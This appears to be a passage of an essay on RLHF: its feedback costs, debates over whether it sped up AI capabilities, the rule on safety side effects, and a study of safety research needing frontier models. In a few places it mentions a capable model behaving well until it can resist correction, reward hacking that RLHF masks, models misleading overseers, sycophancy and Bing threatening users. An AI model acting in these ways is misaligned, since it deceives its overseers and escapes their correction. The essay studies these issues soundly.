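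This is a good reply to anyone who wants a complete theory of value before training starts. It also fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' concession that learned rewards are acceptable for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people will usually trade one value against another. But a negotiated standard has its own conflicts. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) find tensions within the three standards that assistants are most often trained to meet.

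But gradual improvement depends on people noticing harm and still regarding it as harm. They may not notice it when errors are hidden or nobody can check the work. Bob would no longer regard it as harm, because he would report each further step into conspiracy theories as an improvement. Preferences are a sensible working target for a chatbot that writes birthday messages, but a much riskier one for a system that acts out of sight or shapes what its users want.

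### Robots, language models and the price of an answer

Perhaps groups ignore one another's results because they face different problems, and their assumptions matter little. Robotics is a good test case because it shares much of the mathematics of RLHF but has far less feedback to work with.

Suppose a laboratory wants 900 comparisons, as many as the 2017 backflip took, but on a real robot. If each comparison requires two 30-second attempts, the robot has to run for 15 hours, not counting the time needed to reset it. Researchers therefore have good reason to choose each comparison carefully. They also use other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations, or physical corrections in which a person pushes the robot's arm to where it should be. A language model can write thousands of answers in 15 hours. Meta was able to collect 1.4 million comparisons of such answers.

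Cost therefore explains much of why methods for choosing questions stayed in robotics, but probably not all of it. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per comparison, halving the number of comparisons Meta collected would have saved at least $700,000, enough to justify some engineering work. Doubts about the methods may also have mattered, since the 2017 team found that its own rule for choosing questions sometimes did worse than choosing at random.

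Incentives are another part of the explanation. Clickbait was eroding viewers' trust in YouTube, and a chatbot that gives dangerous advice is bad for Meta, so both companies had commercial reasons to act. Flattery, however, pleases customers, at least for a while, and OpenAI only made sycophancy a reason to block releases after a public failure. We expect a company to adopt a correction sooner when the fault it fixes annoys users.

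To separate these practical barriers from conceptual ones, imagine that comparisons of the usual kind cost nothing. A purely financial barrier would disappear. None of the six problems would, although some of them would respond to other kinds of spending:

| Assumption | What would help | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| "Alignment" has one meaning | Saying what has to be aligned with what | Conceptual |
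| Errors are simple noise | Experiments on how raters really go wrong | Practical, with a conceptual limit on learning biases from choices alone |
| Raters see what matters | Fuller records and more time to read them | Mostly practical |
| Preferences stay fixed | Deciding which version of a person counts | Conceptual |
| One score can represent many people | Recording who chose and how much it mattered, then deciding how to weigh them | Practical, then conceptual |
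| People can judge the outputs | Reliable help with judging | Technical and unsolved |

Zhi-Xuan's challenge is conceptual too, but an engineer can act on part of it with little effort by writing down the standard that raters should apply. Anthropic's constitutional AI already does something like this.

The difference between language-model and robotics tasks is shrinking. When a language model gave one answer and stopped, its developers could ignore much of what roboticists had learned about long sequences of actions. A model that works as an agent for hours takes many steps, changes its surroundings and does much of its work unobserved. Having people compare two such runs in full is slow and expensive, so language-model developers may now have more use for the careful questions and richer feedback used in robotics.

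## Did safety research on human feedback speed up capabilities?

Safety researchers at OpenAI did much of the work that made human feedback a practical way to train language models, and companies now use it to build better products. Whether this sped up capabilities depends on what would have happened if those researchers had worked on something else. Another team might have developed RLHF a few months later, or companies might have managed with a cruder method.

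Nobody can observe how capabilities would have developed without the safety research, so the dispute depends on estimates. The most detailed exchange took place in early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputed his account.

### A few days

Christiano never expected RLHF to be a complete solution. People can't always judge the consequences of an action, and a capable system might behave well until it is strong enough to resist correction. But he thought researchers would make little progress on these problems until someone had built the simple version, because it is hard to interest people in a speculative flaw in a method nobody has tried.

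He thought the harm from any speedup was small, because RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. He also expected faster progress later to cancel out part of any delay, because people who underestimated what models could do would invest less for a while and then rush to catch up.

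In a footnote added later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on both RLHF and early language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. This might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

The arithmetic is simple. If someone's work raises the pace of progress by a fraction $s$ for a time $T$, the field ends that period ahead by

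$$\Delta t=sT$$

Four years is 1,461 days, so a speed-up of 0.3% gives $0.003\times 1{,}461\approx 4.4$ days. The answer changes in proportion to the assumed speed-up:

| Speed-up over four years | Time gained |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5 days |
| 0.3% | 4.4 days |
| 1% | 15 days |
| 3% | 44 days |
| 10% | 146 days |

This calculation assumes that the work doesn't affect the pace of progress afterwards. That is doubtful if the work leads to a product that attracts investment for years. Progress that was 1% faster from 2021 to 2026, for example, would add another 22 days to the speedup.

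The footnote also covers only one person. For safety research as a whole, Christiano guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored any side effects on capabilities, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. He thought that even adding 10% more capabilities researchers would speed it up by only about 3%, because extra people bring diminishing returns and computing power is a constraint.

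### Ten billion dollars

Habryka thought this missed the most important effect. He called RLHF "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and said ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that its effect equaled about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research.

Christiano first thought this figure was unreasonable, but he and Habryka were counting different things. Habryka was counting all spending on AI in 2023, including spending inside large companies, and guessed that the total was between $200 billion and $500 billion. Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of that. If progress rose in proportion to spending, one year at this level would move progress forward by one to two and a half weeks. Christiano expected diminishing returns and put the gain at under a week.

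Once Christiano and Habryka had sorted this out, their estimates were much closer than they had seemed. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Habryka's figure was higher partly because he expected more of the new money to go directly towards very general AI systems. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

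These estimates are for ChatGPT, and only part of its effect came from RLHF. Habryka put that part at half or more, so his estimate for RLHF is at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a version trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. If we take "very similar" to mean that RLHF accounted for a tenth of the total, his range falls to 0.7 to 2.8 days. So their disagreement about RLHF's share matters about as much as their disagreement about ChatGPT's total effect.

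Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users and made it easy to try, and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought that without ChatGPT, people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT.

Suppose the new interest in AI sped up progress by 20%, and ChatGPT brought that interest forward by 15 weeks. The field would gain three weeks' worth of progress at the old pace, which would take two and a half weeks at the new pace. This is within Christiano's range for ChatGPT. But GPT-4 was also trained with RLHF, so the calculation doesn't show what would have happened without RLHF.

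### Was supervised training good enough?

*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* (2023) supports Christiano's view that the chat interface mattered. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the model behind ChatGPT had been available to developers for about ten months before OpenAI built the product. He had expected one of them to build something similar, and OpenAI had encouraged them to. One reader objected that OpenAI's rules had long prohibited most interesting uses of chatbots. If so, the lack of a rival product is weaker evidence about what the model could do.

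Altman was also speaking loosely, since OpenAI kept improving its models during those ten months. One person who had tested an earlier model, text-davinci-002, in conversation found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. The improvement could have come from RLHF or from ChatGPT's apparent ability to keep track of a longer conversation.

A better comparison is between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained by supervised fine-tuning, and its successor text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests that suggested a real but modest improvement. OpenAI's earlier work on summaries showed a larger improvement, but didn't settle how well supervised training would do with better examples.

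In May 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities fine-tuned LIMA, a model with 65 billion parameters, using supervised training on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and no reinforcement learning. People rated its answers as equal to or better than text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. This is good evidence for Christiano's view, although LIMA started from a different pretrained model than text-davinci-003.

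The LIMA paper also reported that the model was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a bad answer. This matters because a company may care more about its chatbot's worst answers than its average ones. Habryka argued that it would be much harder to prevent controversial answers by writing examples. Christiano replied that examples give developers finer control, but he agreed that training on them works less well.

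Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, settled the matter. It threatened and insulted some users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. But his comparison depends on that guess. Others pointed out that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not, which suggests poor training in general. It could also search the web, and some users were deliberately planting pages for it to find.

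Supervised training probably could have produced a chatbot that impressed people in early 2023, but a large company might not have been comfortable selling it to everyone. Supervised training can also use human feedback. OpenAI's supervised models, for example, learned partly from answers that human raters had given top marks. Doing without reinforcement learning might therefore have changed little, and would have changed less than doing without human judgements.

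### Would another company have done it?

Habryka's best evidence is his claim that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He gave the interval as a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which makes his point stronger.

Other companies did have related projects:

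| Company | Project | Connection with OpenAI's RLHF team |
|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA, a chatbot described in January 2022, learned from human ratings without reinforcement learning | No obvious one |
| Anthropic | A chat assistant trained with RLHF, which it used for research before ChatGPT | Several former members |
| DeepMind | Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, described in September 2022 | Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI |

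People from the original team worked on both chatbots trained with RLHF, so neither chatbot can show that others would have invented the method independently. LaMDA is better evidence that others would have found something like it. Google had people rate the chatbot's replies and used the ratings to train it to filter and rank its own answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika also point out that search engines, recommender systems and translation systems were already using human feedback.

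After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Anthropic released Claude and Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, and Meta published Llama 2-Chat that July. These releases show that a company could adopt learning from human feedback within months once it knew the method worked and had a commercial reason to use it, but they don't show how long the company would have taken to develop the method without OpenAI's papers.

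Christiano argued that even at OpenAI someone else would have done the work. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful systems. Christiano thought Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and done the same work or something equally good. Habryka didn't consider this independent evidence, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had convinced him it would speed up commercial AI.

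I suspect something close to RLHF would have appeared without the safety researchers, but later and in a cruder form. The length of that delay affects both how much their work helped safety and how much it sped up capabilities. If others would have developed RLHF a year later, safety researchers gained at most a year's head start on its problems. Christiano has to argue that this year was worth more to safety than to capabilities.

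Christiano admits that the head start on RLHF was less useful than he had hoped. He had expected debate, and methods that break a task into parts, to become interesting with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models roughly a hundred times larger. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on things that suited smaller models. He finds this the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact.

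He also thinks critics are focusing on the wrong work, because safety-minded people probably sped up AI much more by helping to train large language models such as GPT-3 than by researching human feedback. They knew that training these models would be a big advance in capabilities, so it wasn't a side effect of safety research.

### Fixing the faults people notice

Safety research might also do harm by making a dangerous system look ready for sale. For example, a cleaning robot that sometimes injures people is hard to sell. If researchers fix its common faults but miss a rare, catastrophic one, a company may release a robot it would otherwise have held back. This is most worrying if the catastrophic fault appears suddenly. If faults gradually get worse as systems improve, researchers who fix the small ones should learn something about the large ones.

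Critics also complained that RLHF hides problems. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, and that if companies didn't have RLHF, they would hide the same problems with cruder methods. He also expected RLHF to help researchers produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers.

Later evidence supports both sides. Anthropic's 2025 experiment on reward hacking gave researchers the kind of realistic example Christiano had wanted. But ordinary RLHF corrected the model's behaviour only in conversation, so a company that tested only conversations could have thought the problem was solved.

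### A rule about side effects

Before ChatGPT existed, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that safety research should improve safety *relative* to capabilities. To apply this rule, researchers would use ordinary performance tests to check whether their safety methods also improve capabilities. More cautious researchers would look for methods that have almost no such effect.

They reason that a more intelligent system can be either safer or more dangerous, so a safety gain that comes with extra intelligence may not reduce the total risk. They also reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study future problems, because researchers can already study many safety problems and plenty of other people are working on capabilities. For human feedback, they suggest teaching models about lasting values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of which answer a user prefers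 for a task.

The basic rule and its cautious version can conflict. Suppose safety and capabilities both start at 10 on some scale. Project A adds 1 to safety and nothing to capabilities, while project B adds 10 to safety and 1 to capabilities. Project A raises the ratio of safety to capabilities to 11/10 (1.1), and project B raises it to 20/11 (about 1.8). The basic rule favours B, but the cautious version favours A.

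Christiano used the same increments to argue for B in an online exchange with a defender of the cautious version. He would judge a project by

$$\text{safety progress}-X\times\text{acceleration},$$

where $X$ is the amount of safety progress worth giving up to avoid one unit of acceleration. Project B is better if $10-X>1$, so if $X$ is less than 9. The numbers are invented and nobody knows the real value of $X$, but Christiano's point is that people who object to side effects should at least try to estimate it. His opponent replied that individual researchers make poor judges of such trade-offs. They work under commercial pressure and can easily persuade themselves that their project is worth it, so a stricter rule is safer in practice.

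RLHF is a hard case for either version because it makes models both more useful and more obedient. In a questionnaire by Hendrycks and Mazeika, researchers assess whether their own work improves general capabilities, such as "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness". InstructGPT was meant to improve both, but its training also lowered its scores on some standard tests, an effect called the alignment tax. Someone who measured capabilities with those tests would therefore think the work had not advanced them.

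Another question is whether a method trades off strongly against general capabilities or economic value, since competition could then push companies to abandon it. A method can therefore be rated worse for making a model much less useful, as well as for making it more useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika say no single answer is decisive, but RLHF would get a mixed assessment however well it worked.

The question is hard to answer partly because "capabilities" can mean a model's general skill or its commercial value. Suppose a chatbot stops making up sources. If it now knows more, its general skill has improved. If it has learned to admit when it doesn't know, Hendrycks and Mazeika would count that as honesty or calibration (having the right amount of confidence), and so as safety. Christiano objected that confident falsehoods were a major obstacle to selling AI systems, so a more honest model would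 also be worth a lot to companies. His opponent accepted that safety has commercial value but thought this sped up AI far less than direct work on capabilities.

RLHF's commercial effect may be larger than its effect on test scores. Habryka's argument is mainly about users, investors and rival companies. A method could attract billions of dollars without changing any test score, and the measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend would not detect that effect.

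Altman holds the strongest opposing view. In the same interview, he says that capabilities and alignment are "almost the same thing" and that progress on each has helped the other. Christiano disagrees with this too. He cares about how safe systems are when they reach a given level of capability, and reaching that level sooner doesn't make them safer.

### The criticism in 2025 and 2026

Nielsen (2025) makes a broader version of this criticism in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that much alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. He worries mainly about the power that a superintelligent system would give people, for example to design a virus, even if the system never escaped human control.

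Nielsen adds that people can easily reuse techniques for building safe models to build less safe ones. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model much more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen's claim fits RLHF fairly well, because a reward model learns whatever its raters choose to reward.

This is a good argument against treating obedience as the whole of safety. Whether RLHF research did harm still depends partly on how much it sped up capabilities. Modest benefits could easily outweigh a speedup of four days, but Nielsen's criticism is much more serious if the speedup was several months.

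Losing a given amount of time also matters more if little is left. Christiano now sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Four days is about 0.4% of that time, and 16 weeks, the top of Habryka's range for ChatGPT, is about 10%.

### Does safety research need better models?

Some companies argue that building more capable systems is justified because capabilities research also helps safety research. Anthropic, for example, has said that safety researchers need to work with "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. A 2026 study tested how often the research in 521 AI safety papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025 needed such models.

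The study used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score each contribution from 1 to 4. GPT-5.6 Sol received the contribution's text and date, the models used in the research, and information about the most capable model available at the time. A contribution could score a 4 only if its main result depended on using a frontier model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 477 contributions and left the other 44 unscored for lack of evidence.

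| Score | What the main result needed | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No experiments on AI models | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Smaller, older or specialised models | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Weaker models were enough, but stronger ones helped | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | A frontier model | 13 | 2.7% |

Skalse and colleagues' formal definition of reward hacking scored 1 because it rests on proofs. A 2024 OpenAI paper on deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about written safety rules before answering, scored 4 because its main results came from o1, then a frontier model.

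Influential work depended more on strong models. Among the quarter of papers with the most citations per year, 7.3% needed a frontier model and 47.9% benefited from stronger ones. Dependence also varied widely by subject. All 43 theory contributions scored 1 or 2, while most work on evaluations scored 3.

The 2.7% figure is less certain than it looks. The study checked only ten of the AI's classifications by hand, and five matched. The other five differed by one point, with the AI scoring higher in four. None of these disagreements involved a score of 4, so we don't know how accurate the classifier was for the most important category.

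As another check, the author classified 100 of the contributions under three versions of the instructions. Depending on the version, 0% to 5% needed frontier models and 30% to 40% benefited from stronger models. The study therefore supports the claim that few published results needed a frontier model, but it can't cover unpublished work inside companies, where such results are probably more common.

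A larger problem for this dispute is that the frontier keeps advancing. A 2025 experiment on a 2023 model can score 2, even though that model exists only because capabilities had advanced. The share of work scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, when researchers began using capable chat models. The study measures how often researchers needed the newest model, but not how much safety research would have been possible if progress had stopped in 2020.

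Christiano's experience with debate shows why this matters for human feedback. The models available to him were too weak for the experiments he wanted to run. If someone ran them in 2026 on a two-year-old model, they would probably count under the study's rubric as research that didn't need a frontier model.
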